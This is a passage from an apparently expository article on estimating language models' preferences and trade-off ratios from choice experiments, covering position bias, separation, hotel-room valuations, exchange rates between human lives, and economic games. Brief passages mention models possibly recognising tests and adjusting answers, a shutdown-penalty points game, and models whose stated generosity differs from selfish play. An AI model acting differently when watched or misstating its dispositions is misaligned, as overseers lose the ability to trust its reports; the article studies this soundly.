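The bias isn't really constant, though. For Qwen 3 (14B), Buchanan and Foster estimated an average pull of 1.4 score units towards the first position in the main pairs. For pairs of identical portfolios, the model's test result implies an average pull of at least 7.7 units. Unlike a single fitted constant, averaging the two orders of each pair still works when the bias varies from pair to pair, provided it is the same in both orders of a given pair.

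The bias decides the choice more often when the options are closer in value. In the pooled results for the open models, position determined none of the 1,260 choices in which one portfolio was better in both respects, 14% of those that required a trade-off between risk and return, and 42% of those between portfolios with equal estimated utility. Buchanan and Foster say at one point that models show this bias only when the portfolios are exactly the same, but the 14% figure contradicts that. This matters because a researcher needs questions that require a trade-off in order to estimate a ratio.

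Averaging choices over both orders, unlike averaging scores, also makes preferences look weaker than they are. Suppose a model's preference for a portfolio is worth 1 score unit and its bias towards first place is worth 3. The model then picks the portfolio 98% of the time when it comes first and 12% when it comes second. The average is 55%, which would mean a preference of only 0.2 units if there were no bias. A researcher with only sampled choices should therefore record the order and fit the constant for position bias.

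### Choices without randomness

At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score. A model should then always give the same answer to the same question, although Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial services still vary a little. Reusens and colleagues ran most of their hotel-room choices at this setting. They explain that the random part of their choice model then stands for unobserved variation between questions.

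The scale parameter has a different meaning at temperature zero. Any apparent randomness now comes from the researcher's formula, which never captures everything that affects a score. The estimated scale is high when a model's choices follow the formula closely and low when they also depend on details the formula leaves out, even if the model always repeats its answers exactly. Doubling every score in a model would not change its choices, because the same option would still score highest. Scale estimates from temperature zero and temperature 1 therefore measure different things, and repeating a question at temperature zero adds almost no information.

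#### When a formula predicts every choice

When the formula fits every choice perfectly, the choice model has no finite best-fitting coefficients. Suppose a language model chooses between two hotel rooms that are identical except that one has a harbour view. It chooses the room with the view when that room costs $10 or $30 more, but not when it costs $50 more. Each row of the table gives a pair of coefficients and the probability that a logit model with those coefficients would produce these three answers.

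| View coefficient | Price coefficient, per dollar | Value of the view | Probability of all three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.1 | $40 | 51% |
| 8 | −0.2 | $40 | 77% |
| 20 | −0.5 | $40 | 98.7% |
| 40 | −1 | $40 | 99.99% |
| 160 | −5 | $32 | over 99.99% |

Larger coefficients always fit better, so there is no best finite estimate. The data don't determine the ratio either, because any value between $30 and $50 fits equally well if the coefficients are large enough. Software that stops after a fixed number of steps will probably report very large coefficients and a value near $40, but only because $40 is halfway between the prices on either side of the switch. If the highest price had been $90 instead of $50 and the model had refused it, the software would report about $60.

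Statisticians call this *separation*. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) recounts Albert and Anderson's 1984 proof that a logit model has an infinite estimate exactly when some combination of the attributes separates the answers in this way. According to *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018), separation can happen even when there are far more answers than attributes.

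Reusens and colleagues had this problem with Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the prompt described the user as a student on a tight budget, the model always booked the cheaper room, so they could not estimate a choice model. Each booking shows only that the more expensive room's extras were worth less than the price difference. Llama 3.2 (3B) always chose the first option, which makes the position constant infinite and reveals nothing about the value of any room feature.

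In the example, the researcher can narrow the range by asking about prices between $30 and $50. It may also be possible to estimate some ratios when one attribute decides most of the choices. *Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models* (2019) shows that an analyst can sometimes set aside the perfectly predicted answers and estimate the remaining coefficients from the rest. If a model always takes the cheaper room but chooses less predictably when prices are equal, those equal-price choices could show how it trades a view against a minibar, but not what either is worth in money.

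Raising the temperature helps only if the score gaps are small enough for the noise to matter. In one test from *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, 300 separate requests to Llama 3.3 (70B) for a travel destination produced only two different answers. Reading an open model's scores is better, because you can easily distinguish a gap of 8 from a gap of 12, even though both lead to practically the same choice every time.

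### Choices after reasoning

Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which makes the score of the final letter a poor measure of the strength of preference. If the reasoning ends by recommending portfolio B, the letter B will have a very high score even if a second attempt would have ended by recommending A. The overall probability of answering B is an average over all the chains of reasoning the model might have written. Changing the temperature changes which chains are likely, so it does not necessarily multiply every coefficient by the same number.

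A researcher can still collect final answers from many attempts and fit a logit model to them, as she would with people. Buchanan and Foster did this kind of comparison for four small open models, with these results:

| Model | κ without reasoning | κ with reasoning | β × 1,000 without | β × 1,000 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.04 | 0.18 | 9.1 | 5.0 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.10 | 0.24 | 11.4 | 6.5 |
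| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.25 | 0.26 | 7.9 | 9.7 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.31 | 0.61 | 3.1 | 3.9 |

Reasoning made choices more predictable, most of all in Llama. It also changed β, which greater predictability alone would not have done. β fell by over 40% in two models and rose by about a quarter in the other two, and Gemma 2 replaced Ministral as the most risk-averse model. Reasoning increased the position bias in all four models and reversed its direction in Qwen.

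The one-letter method therefore measures a model's disposition when it answers at once, which may differ from its disposition when it reasons first. Researchers can no longer measure the former in the strongest closed models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that reasoning is always on, and that users must leave the temperature unset and cannot write the beginning of the model's answer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot run without reasoning, and that OpenAI's models do not accept a temperature setting or report token probabilities while reasoning is on. Users can turn reasoning off in some other OpenAI models, such as GPT-6.1 Terra. For Fable 5.2 or Astra, a researcher has only the final answers and has to estimate the scale from them, as she would for a human respondent.

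## Trade-off ratios measured in AI systems

### Hotel rooms in Hong Kong

The hotel-room study by Reusens and colleagues is an ordinary choice experiment with language models in place of guests. Each room had a city or harbour view, was on the 10th, 18th or 26th floor, and cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night. It came with or without access to the hotel club, alcohol in the free minibar, a guest smartphone and free cancellation. The researchers randomly paired the 480 possible rooms into 240 choices, gave these to Llama 3.3 (70B), GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and fitted a separate logit model to the answers from each. They took the features from a 2015 study of hotel guests by Masiero, Heo and Pan, which also provides human values for comparison.

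The estimated price coefficients were −1.17 for Llama, −3.12 for GPT-4o and −13.25 for Gemini. The gap between Gemini and Llama does not mean that Gemini is eleven times as thrifty, because its coefficient for club access was also five times as large (9.94 against 1.94). Gemini's choices also followed the formula much more closely, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit that is 0 for a useless model and 1 for a perfect one) of 0.92 against Llama's 0.63. At a temperature of zero, a close fit to the formula produces a high scale.

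Dividing by the price coefficient removes the scale. The researchers had standardized the features before fitting, so they also had to convert the results back into Hong Kong dollars:

| Value in HK$ | Llama 3.3 (70B) | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
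| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Alcohol in the minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| One floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| *Club access ÷ free cancellation* | *1.2* | *1.9* | *1.9* | *3.6* |

All three language models ranked club access first and free cancellation second. The guests ranked the view first and free cancellation last among the yes-or-no features. So the models' choices imply different priorities from people's, as well as a greater willingness to pay.

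The last row is the trade-off ratio between club access and free cancellation, which doesn't involve money. GPT-4o would pay about 60% more than Gemini for each feature, so the ratio is about the same for both models. We would expect this if the models gave the two features the same relative weight but GPT-4o gave price less weight.

Llama's two largest values call for some caution. The biggest price difference between any two rooms was HK$1,600, so no question offered club access for the estimated HK$1,874 more. The estimate comes partly from questions in which Llama chose between a room with club access and one that was cheaper and also had another advantage, such as a better view. It therefore depends on the assumption that the values of separate features add up.

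Reusens and colleagues also repeated all 240 choices with the two rooms in the opposite order. The ratio of club access to free cancellation barely changed, at 1.2 for Llama, 2.0 for GPT-4o and 1.8 for Gemini. But Llama's value for the view fell from HK$511 to HK$193, while GPT-4o's rose from HK$116 to HK$365, so which model valued the view more depended on the order of the rooms. A likely reason is that 240 choices provide little information about a feature that seldom decides the outcome. GPT-4o's coefficient for the view was not statistically significant in the original order. A uniform bias towards one position can't explain the reversal, because the choice model includes a constant for it.

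Some differences between the language models remain after the swap. Averaged over both orders, Llama's willingness to pay is 8 times Gemini's for the smartphone, 3.4 times for free cancellation, and 1.4 to 2.6 times for everything else. If Llama differed from Gemini only in giving price about half as much weight, all its values would be about twice Gemini's. That roughly accounts for the other features, but not for the smartphone.

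### Changing the guest and the description

In another version of the experiment, the prompt added that the user was on a business trip, and that the company was paying for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible. If this only made price matter less, every value would rise by the same factor. The factors were in fact very uneven:

| Business value ÷ original value | Llama 3.3 (70B) | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
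|---|---|---|---|
| Club access | 5.2 | 9.4 | 109 |
| Free cancellation | 2.2 | 1.5 | 26 |
| Guest smartphone | 3.6 | 4.0 | 131 |
| Harbour view | 1.6 | 2.6 | 65 |
| Alcohol in the minibar | 6.1 | 3.3 | 115 |
| One floor higher | 5.0 | 5.7 | 93 |

Gemini's choices now implied that it would pay HK$92,562 a night for club access. Price had almost stopped affecting its choices, so every dollar value rose sharply. But that alone would raise every value by the same factor, and one of Gemini's factors is five times another. The ratio of club access to free cancellation, which doesn't involve price, also rose, from 1.2 to 2.7 for Llama, from 1.9 to 11.9 for GPT-4o and from 1.9 to 8.0 for Gemini.

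This isn't necessarily a fault, since it makes sense for an assistant told to make someone comfortable at an employer's expense to give more weight to evening cocktails than to refunds. But it means the ratio applies to a language model paired with a particular user description, not to the model alone.

Business travellers in the human study valued every feature at about 1.25 times what leisure travellers did. As with the salmon premiums, this uniformity probably arose because the analysis allowed only the price coefficient to differ between the groups. If so, the ratios between features could not have differed, and the study does not offer a real contrast with the AI results.

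Another version showed the language models three earlier bookings in which the user always took the more expensive room. Llama's value for club access rose 6.4-fold and its value for the view 25.7-fold. Llama had originally valued the view about a quarter as much as club access. It valued the view less than a tenth as much as club access in the business traveller version, and slightly more than club access in the version with the three bookings. So two ways of conveying that a guest doesn't mind paying moved the same ratio in opposite directions. The researchers had generated the bookings at random, so the expensive rooms may have had other things in common that Llama responded to.

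For a student travelling on a tight budget, Llama and GPT-4o each took the cheaper room in more than 95% of choices, so fewer than 12 of each model's 240 answers show what it would pay extra for. GPT-4o's original order reversed, with free cancellation worth more than twice as much as club access, and Llama's value for club access was negative, but so few answers are weak evidence for either result.

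The wording of a single feature also affected its value. The original prompt described most features in a few words but explained that the club served breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When Reusens and colleagues removed this explanation, Llama's value for club access fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. Averaged over both orders, the value fell by almost half for all three language models. Adding that the harbour was full of famous people's boats and offered beautiful sunsets nearly doubled the value of the view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two models.

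Some of this is reasonable, since a guest who doesn't know that the club serves breakfast should pay less for it. Still, describing one feature more fully than another changes the ratio, and scale correction can't fix this because the extra words affect only one coefficient. If Llama's value for free cancellation stayed the same when the club's description was shortened, its ratio of 1.2 would fall to about 0.5.

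In a gentler test, the researchers reworded all the descriptions without changing their content. Gemini's values changed little across three rewordings, GPT-4o's changed more, and some of Llama's turned negative, so the high value Llama appeared to place on the smartphone may not be very robust. Gemini's values also changed least when the researchers drew new pairs of rooms. Raising the temperature to 0.7 or quoting prices in US dollars mostly made less difference. The formula fitted several smaller language models so badly, or implied such a strong preference for high prices, that the researchers did not report their values.

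### From choices to exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. These exchange rates have attracted far more attention than the hotel values. Both are trade-off ratios, but the calculation behind the exchange rates is much more sensitive to error.

The researchers began with outcomes such as "N people from country X are saved from terminal illness", for many values of N and several countries. They showed the language model two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, usually ten times per question at a temperature of 1 and with both orders. To these answers they fitted a *Thurstonian* model, a relative of the logit in which the noise follows a normal distribution. Each outcome has its own average utility μ and its own variance σ²,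 and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[ (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying every μ and every σ by the same number leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the units of utility are as arbitrary here as in the logit.

Next, they fitted a curve to each good:

utility of N units = a × ln(N) + b

With a logarithm, each doubling of N adds the same amount of utility. The exchange rate is the ratio of quantities at which two goods have equal utility. If goods X and Y have the same slope a,

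units of Y per unit of X = exp[ (bₓ − bᵧ) / a ]

Doubling the scale doubles both the gap between the b's and the slope, so dividing the gap by the slope cancels the change. Errors in the gap remain, and the exponential magnifies them. The table shows their effect for an illustrative slope of 0.5 and comparison noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| Utility gap | How often the model picks X when the numbers are equal | Exchange rate |
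|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 76% | 4.1 |
| 1.0 | 84% | 7.4 |
| 1.3 | 90% | 13.5 |

In the hotel study, a 30% error in a feature's coefficient would change its dollar value by 30%. Here the same error in the gap almost halves or doubles the rate. Ten answers to one question can't distinguish 84% from 90%. The fitted utilities are more precise because they pool many questions, but pooling doesn't remove a bias that favours one good in every question. If the mere mention of one country added 0.3 units of utility, that country's rate against every other country would be 1.8 times too high.

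The slope matters at least as much. It acts like the price coefficient, since it measures how strongly the model's preferences depend on the number of people saved. Halving it squares every exchange rate, which would turn a rate of 7.4 into one of 55. A mild preference between two groups can therefore produce an enormous rate if the language model hardly distinguishes saving 500 people from saving 600. An estimated slope that is too high or too low would change the size of every rate but not the order of the groups. For a reported rate of 10, the true rate would be about 16 if the slope estimate were 20% too high and about 6 if it were 20% too low.

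When two goods have different slopes, the exchange rate between them depends on the quantity. With slopes of 0.5 for X and 0.4 for Y and a gap of 1, one unit of X is worth about 12 units of Y, but 100 units of X are worth about 3,850 units of Y, or about 39 each. A chart with one bar per country doesn't show how the rate changes with quantity.

Mazeika and colleagues report that the logarithmic curves usually fit very well, and they leave out any good whose mean squared error exceeds 0.05. That limit is fairly loose for this purpose, because a typical outcome at the limit lies 0.22 units from the curve. With a slope of 0.5, that distance corresponds to a quantity about 56% too large or 36% too small.

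The robustness checks show that the broad ordering of GPT-4o's utilities is stable, but not that its exchange rates are. The checks varied the language, spelling, phrasing and option labels, and inserted the questions into long software-engineering tasks. GPT-4o's utilities correlated strongly across these versions. The utilities range from about −3 to 3, so moving a few of them by 0.3 would hardly affect a correlation over a long list of outcomes, but it could nearly double an exchange rate.

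They also found that when a language model has no clear preference, it often picks the same letter whichever order the options are in. They treat this as indifference and average the two orders, which made their utilities predict new choices better. Averaging also helps with exchange rates. It can make preferences look weaker than they are, but two equally good outcomes still come out at 50–50 if the pull towards one letter is the same in both orders. A researcher who searched directly for the quantities at which the model is indifferent would therefore not need to trust the slope or the size of the gap.

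A more basic objection is that the question is ambiguous. An option that mentions 500 people saved in one country does not say what happens to the people in the other option. A language model may therefore be choosing the better of two pieces of good news, not deciding who dies. When one reader re-ran the experiment with GPT-4o and stated in each option who would be saved and who would die, the model's preferences between nationalities and religions became much weaker. The utilities arguably should change, since the longer options describe different states of the world, but people who read "ten American lives for one Japanese life" will imagine the version in which the others die.

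### Newer models and other tasks

In *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, the pseudonymous blogger arctotherium (2025) ran the published code on models available in October 2025. The commentary is strongly political and the charts give no margins of error, but the comparison covers many more systems than the original charts.

GPT-4o's ranking of countries was not typical. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest, valuing Nigerians most and Americans and Europeans much less. Gemini 2.5 Flash valued its highest-ranked nationality only 33% more than its lowest, and DeepSeek V3.2 valued Americans most. Results by race varied less between models. Most valued white people's lives well below those of other groups, with GPT-5 doing so at a rate of about 20 to 1. Grok 4 Fast was the exception, valuing the groups roughly equally.

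The exchange rates also depended on the unit used in the question. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose between saving people from terminal illness, its results by race were similar to GPT-5's. When it chose between extra years of healthy life, it valued white people about half as much as others. When it chose between deaths, it valued white people more than Middle Eastern people. Many answers to the questions about deaths were unusable, which may explain part of the difference. A model with a fixed exchange rate between two groups should have given similar results for all three units.

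One of the small models, GPT-5 Nano, apparently preferred more deaths in China to fewer. Like a positive price coefficient in the hotel study, this result more likely means that the method failed than that the preference is real, although arctotherium takes it at face value. All these runs used one-letter answers without reasoning, because reasoning would have cost about a hundred times as much.

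*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's values depend on what it is doing. The researchers gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same choices between two outcomes, either as a bare question or as a decision they had to make to write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason briefly before answering. The researchers estimated utilities for 50 outcomes in each setting.

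The broad order of the outcomes stayed much the same, but exchange rates changed by a factor of 2.47 at the median. By the arithmetic above, at a slope of 0.5, a shift of only 0.45 units of utility is enough to change an exchange rate that much. A shift of that size is too small to reorder outcomes that lie far apart, but it can reverse the order of close ones, and Trhlik and colleagues did find that rankings within a single domain varied substantially.

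They ran a companion experiment on countries, with questions such as which has "better vibes" and which has a higher life expectancy. For each model and question, they tested whether two writing tasks led to different rankings of 15 countries. The difference was significant in 37% of 300 tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, was the most sensitive, with 33 of its 60 tests significant, compared with 15 for Llama 3.1 (8B). On Llama 3.3 (70B), changing the task had much larger effects than paraphrasing or changing the temperature. So Gemini may not be as steady across different tasks as it was when Reusens and colleagues reworded the hotel descriptions.

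Trhlik and colleagues argue that changing the task differs from assigning a persona, because nobody tells the model to be someone else. The distinction isn't sharp, though, because someone who asks for a Reddit post presumably wants one that sounds like Reddit, and a first-person video script is written in the user's voice. Some of the shift may therefore reflect the model's predictions about writers and audiences. The ratios would then reveal less about the model's own dispositions, though they would be just as relevant to what it writes.

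### Sharing a pot of money

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) studied trade-offs with a game in which open-weight models divided a pot of money with another player who could not punish a low offer. Most models offered close to half, whatever the size of the pot, but Gemma 3 offered nothing.

To turn offers into preferences, the researchers assumed that a model offering a share p of the pot gets the value

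v = (1 − p) − α × max(1 − 2p, 0) − β × max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is the money the model keeps. The parameter α measures how much of its own money the model would sacrifice to avoid having more than the other player, and β measures the same for having less. Because money has a coefficient of 1, α and β are already trade-off ratios. A separate parameter, λ, measures the noise. For most of the models, α was between about 1.5 and 3.7, compared with about 0.42 in a meta-analysis of human experiments. Cook and colleagues conclude that the models are more averse to inequality than people are.

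The estimates can't support such a precise comparison, because this game does not separate a model's preferences from the noise in its choices. For example, a model with α = 1.5, β = 0.5 and λ = 0.3 would make every offer exactly as often as one with α = 2.5, β = 1.5 and λ = 0.6, because the second model's stronger dislike of inequality offsets its greater noise. Every dollar a player gives away changes both its own payoff and the inequality at once, so the offers don't show how it would trade one against the other. The data can show whether α is above 0.5, the point at which a player prefers an equal split to keeping everything. For most of the models it clearly is, which supports a weaker version of the conclusion.

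Offers in the game also depended heavily on the role a model was playing. Llama 4 Scout recommended an offer of about 1% of the pot when it advised "Player A", but offered about 45% when it played Player A itself. Two versions of Mistral Small showed similar increases. A hotel-booking assistant also chooses for somebody else, so its ratios may differ from those it would show when choosing for itself.

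### Models that imitate human respondents

Researchers who use language models as stand-ins for people can check the models' trade-off ratios against human ones, which helps show when a ratio is reliable.

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed about 2,900 Americans pairs of short life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories varied in income, lifespan and hardship at work, among other things. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer the same questions as a person would, either immediately or after reasoning.

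Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people chose as if at random 30% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4 when it answered immediately. They point out that this difference cancels out in the ratios. The table shows the ratios implied by their published coefficients, divided by the human ratios, so 1 means perfect agreement.

| Trade-off | GPT-5.4, answering at once | GPT-5.4, after reasoning |
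|---|---|---|
| Longer life, valued in income | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Less hardship at work, valued in income | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Longer life, valued in less hardship | 2.1 | 1.3 |

Reasoning made GPT-5.4 slightly better at predicting which story a person would choose, but it moved both values measured in income further from the human ones, so a model that predicts choices better does not necessarily have better ratios. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that such trade-offs may rely more on intuition than on deliberation. A simpler possibility is that reasoning led GPT-5.4 to give income less weight relative to the other two attributes, which inflated everything measured in income. In the last row, which leaves out income, its trade-off between longevity and hardship came closer to the human one after reasoning. This evidence is only suggestive, because the human figure for hardship is imprecise.

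In a broader test, *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) replicated six published political science choice experiments, on subjects such as immigration and climate agreements. Five language models were given the demographic profiles of the original respondents. The models often got the direction of an effect right but its size wrong. The estimates differed more between models than sampling error would explain, and changing the temperature affected them much less than changing the model did.

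Some of the errors in size may come from scale. Hung and colleagues measured how much each attribute changed the probability of choosing an option, which grows when choices become less random. A model with the same trade-offs as people but less noise would therefore show effects that were all too large. The climate-agreement experiment fits this description, because the models' effects correlated strongly with the human ones but were far off in size. In other experiments, including one on candidates' gender, the correlation was often weak, which a difference in scale can't cause.

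Human trade-off ratios expressed in money seem especially hard to match without further training. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) describe earlier work in *Synthetic Personalities*: GPT's estimates of willingness to pay were often inaccurate or even had the wrong sign until the researchers fine-tuned the model on human choices from the same product category.

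## Do elicited trade-offs predict what AI systems do?

Economists check a survey by offering the same choices to people who have to pay for what they choose. To check a language model's trade-off ratios this way, a researcher needs choices that have consequences for the model, and it isn't obvious which choices do.

### What counts as a consequence for a model

Money is a good benchmark for people because they have other uses for it. A shopper who pays $3 more for a tender steak has $3 less to spend on wine, and researchers can safely assume that this matters to her. For language models, researchers have tried several substitutes for money.

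Work is the most direct consequence to test. Wang and colleagues made models carry out whichever task they picked, so the models did not have to trust that the consequence would follow. They argue that this also reduces the worry that models recognize tests and adjust their answers, since a model that suspects a test still has to do the work. But a model gives up nothing else when it does a long task, because it has no free time to lose. An experiment in which shoppers buy steak can assume that they mind paying, whereas this one is partly trying to find out whether work is a burden to a model at all.

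Trade-offs involving points in a game are even weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) in which a model tried to earn points but faced a penalty, such as being shut down, if it earned the maximum. Points have only the value the model gives them, and a model that pursues them may just be following the rules of the game.

A researcher can also promise an outcome, such as a sponsor saving 1,000 lives if the model writes a good essay, but the model can't check the promise. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, note that it is hard to give a model credible incentives in a simulation. They add that human experiments can assume people prefer more money to less, but a similar assumption about a model is hard to justify.

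For some purposes, the model need not bear the consequences of its choices. A booking assistant spends its user's money, much as a doctor prescribes drugs for a patient. The natural benchmark is what the assistant buys with a real user's money, but none of the studies below uses such data.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten developers. In one experiment, a model chose between two questions and then answered the one it had chosen. The 200 questions fell into ten categories. Questions in nine of them came from Quora and covered topics such as troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgment. For the tenth category, "leisure", the researchers let models write about any topic and then generated questions that would prompt similar texts.

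In another experiment, models chose between two professional assignments from GDPval, an OpenAI collection of realistic work tasks, and then started on the one they chose. The researchers cut the answers off after 300 tokens to save money, but didn't tell the models beforehand.

Nearly every model preferred leisure questions, and all 20 avoided ethical judgments and product recommendations. What models write when left alone predicts which questions they choose to answer, which is a modest success in predicting behaviour.

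To see whether models share preferences, Wang and colleagues calculated a rank correlation for every pair of models. This is 1 if two models put the options in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The medians were:

| | Groups of items | Single items |
|---|---|---|
| Questions (10 categories) | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Work tasks (9 industry sectors) | 0.53 | 0.46 |

Correlations between models were lower for work tasks, and some were close to zero or slightly negative. This need not mean that the models' preferences differ more, because position bias was also stronger for work tasks, and such bias lowers the correlation even between models with identical preferences. Llama 3.3 (70B) would pick the first of two equally attractive assignments 99.6% of the time, so its choices contain little information about the assignments.

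Differences in scale don't directly affect a rank correlation, since multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the order unchanged. They do affect the study's finding that more capable models have stronger preferences. Wang and colleagues measured strength by how far the fitted choice probabilities were from 50%, so a model that valued the tasks the same as another but chose less randomly would also score higher.

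Their data contain trade-off ratios, although they report the results as scores and rankings. In a further analysis of 514 questions, a high potential for being helpful raised a question's score by 204 points, while a high chance that an honest answer would be unwelcome lowered it by 310. The risk of an unwelcome answer therefore counted about 1.5 times as much as the potential to help, a ratio that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. However, this figure pools all 20 models, so models that choose less randomly may influence it more.

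In a third experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 20 or 40 words, or writing 4 or 8 metaphors. They were usually more likely to choose the shorter version when the task was tedious than when it was creative, especially the more capable models. This is close to measuring an exchange rate between kinds of work, but the models never chose between different tasks, so we can't tell how many words a model would sort for the chance to write a metaphor.

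Wang and colleagues did not ask the models to make the same choices hypothetically, so we can't tell from the study whether hypothetical answers would have predicted the choices they made. We can't tell this from agreement between two models either, because both could behave differently from what they say.

### From survey questions to games

A model's answers to simple questions might predict how it behaves in a more complicated situation, even if it has nothing real at stake in either. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts tested this in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) with Gemma 4 (31B), Muse Glimmer (30B) and Qwen 3.8 (27B).

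The models answered 15 survey instruments, ten of them established in research on people. In a typical question, the model chooses how to divide tokens between itself and either a passive recipient or an environmental charity.

In the behavioural part, the models played three social dilemmas, games in which a player's interests can conflict with the group's. In each round, the model and a scripted partner received 10 tokens and picked a number from 0 to 10. In the public goods game, the number was a contribution that returned less to the giver than they put in but benefited the partner. In the collective-risk dilemma, both players risked losing some of what they had kept if their joint contribution was too small. In the common-pool dilemma, they drew on a shared resource that could collapse. Choices also affected an environmental outcome, counted separately from the tokens. The prompt included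 the rule the partner followed.

#### Exchange rates without a scale

Abels and colleagues use the same utility function for the survey and the games. Apart from a constant that sets the units, it is

utility = m × [(1 − a) × own tokens + a × partner's tokens] − q × gap between the players + e × environmental units

Here m, q and e are the weights on money, equality and the environment, and a is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner. An extra environmental unit adds e to utility and an extra token of money adds m, so the environmental exchange rate is e/m. A player with a rate of 2 would give up at most two tokens for one environmental unit.

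This rate doesn't depend on the model's precision parameter, which acts as the scale. To get specific values for the weights, the researchers require the weights' absolute values to add up to 1.

#### Separating preferences from errors

A model that contributes little in the first round may not care about its partner, or it may have failed to think about later rounds. To allow for this, Abels and colleagues estimate the preferences together with five features of the decision process:

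- precision, or how reliably the model picks options with higher utility
- how much it discounts later rounds
- the probability ω that it considers only the current round
- a tendency to repeat or avoid its previous choice
- the probability ε of a lapse, in which it picks one of the 11 numbers completely at random

The probability of a given choice is then

(1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × probability if it plans ahead + ω × probability if it does not] + ε/11

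Both probabilities inside the brackets come from a logit formula that includes the precision and the tendency to repeat.

Ordinary scale correction deals only with precision, but short-sightedness can also distort the exchange rates by reducing the weight of whatever comes late in the game. In the common-pool dilemma, for example, a player who cares about future income but doesn't plan ahead will take too much now, and an analyst who assumes perfect planning may conclude that the player cares little about the resource. The extra parameters reduce this risk but don't eliminate it because, as Abels and colleagues acknowledge, different combinations of preferences and errors can explain the same choices.

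#### Generous answers and selfish play

Without instructions about what to value, all three models gave their own tokens and the recipient's roughly equal weight in the survey. In the games, they gave almost no weight to the partner's tokens.

The difference matters for behaviour. Suppose each token contributed to the public good returns 0.6 tokens to the giver and 0.8 to the partner, so the giver loses 0.4. If we ignore equality and the environment, a player who values both players' tokens equally should contribute everything, and one who values only its own should contribute nothing.

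Poor planning can't fully explain the gap. In the final round of all three games, when the models had no future rounds to consider, every model still earned more for itself than the survey-based estimates predicted.

The models also gave the environment less weight in the games than in the survey, but this is weaker evidence because a model could reasonably value the environmental units in the two settings differently. In the survey, a unit is a token for a charity or for retiring pollution permits. In the games, it is a number that the researchers rescaled to be comparable with the possible earnings. Tokens for another player are more comparable across the two settings, although the other player made choices only in the games.

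The pattern resembles the results of human experiments with wildlife donations and fair-trade tea, in which people overstated what a moral attribute was worth to them. But here the kind of decision changed between settings, while the tokens bought the models nothing in either one, so the pattern isn't hypothetical bias.

#### Personas and transfer between games

Abels and colleagues then used 24 personas to tell the models what to value. One persona cared only about its own earnings, and another only about the environment. Across the 23 personas with a defined target, the estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the survey.

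Weights can be highly correlated and still imply very different exchange rates. The table shows the average weight on the environment for the persona meant to care only about the environment. The last column shows the exchange rate that weight would imply if the remaining weight were on money.

| Setting | Weight on the environment | Tokens per environmental unit |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.945 | 17 |
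| Public goods | 0.879 | 7 |
| Collective risk | 0.985 | 66 |
| Common pool | 0.423 | 0.7 |

The three large rates are not very informative, because the intended rate is infinite and a tiny change in a weight near 1 changes the rate a lot. But a rate of 0.7 means a model told to care only about the environment would not give up even one token for one unit.

Estimates from one game were a better guide to another game than the survey was, particularly for the weights on money and the environment. The researchers also used a model fitted in one game, without adjustment, to predict choices in another. It usually predicted the chosen number at least as accurately as an ideal planner with the persona's intended preferences did. Models fitted in the collective-risk dilemma gave the best predictions.

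This result is encouraging for predicting behaviour, but it is only indirect evidence that trade-off ratios carry over. The transferred model included the error parameters, so some of its success may come from capturing how an AI system plans or how often it lapses. The personas also included extremes, such as caring only about equality and wanting as much inequality as possible, which a method can tell apart in every game without measuring any exchange rate accurately. Each game and persona had only one wording, so the study doesn't show how much the estimates depend on phrasing.

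### Do preferred outcomes motivate better work?

People often work harder for things they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven language models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, do the same. They first estimated the models' utilities for outcomes involving religions, nationalities, animal species and government policies, using the method behind the exchange rates between lives. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held out of the fitting.

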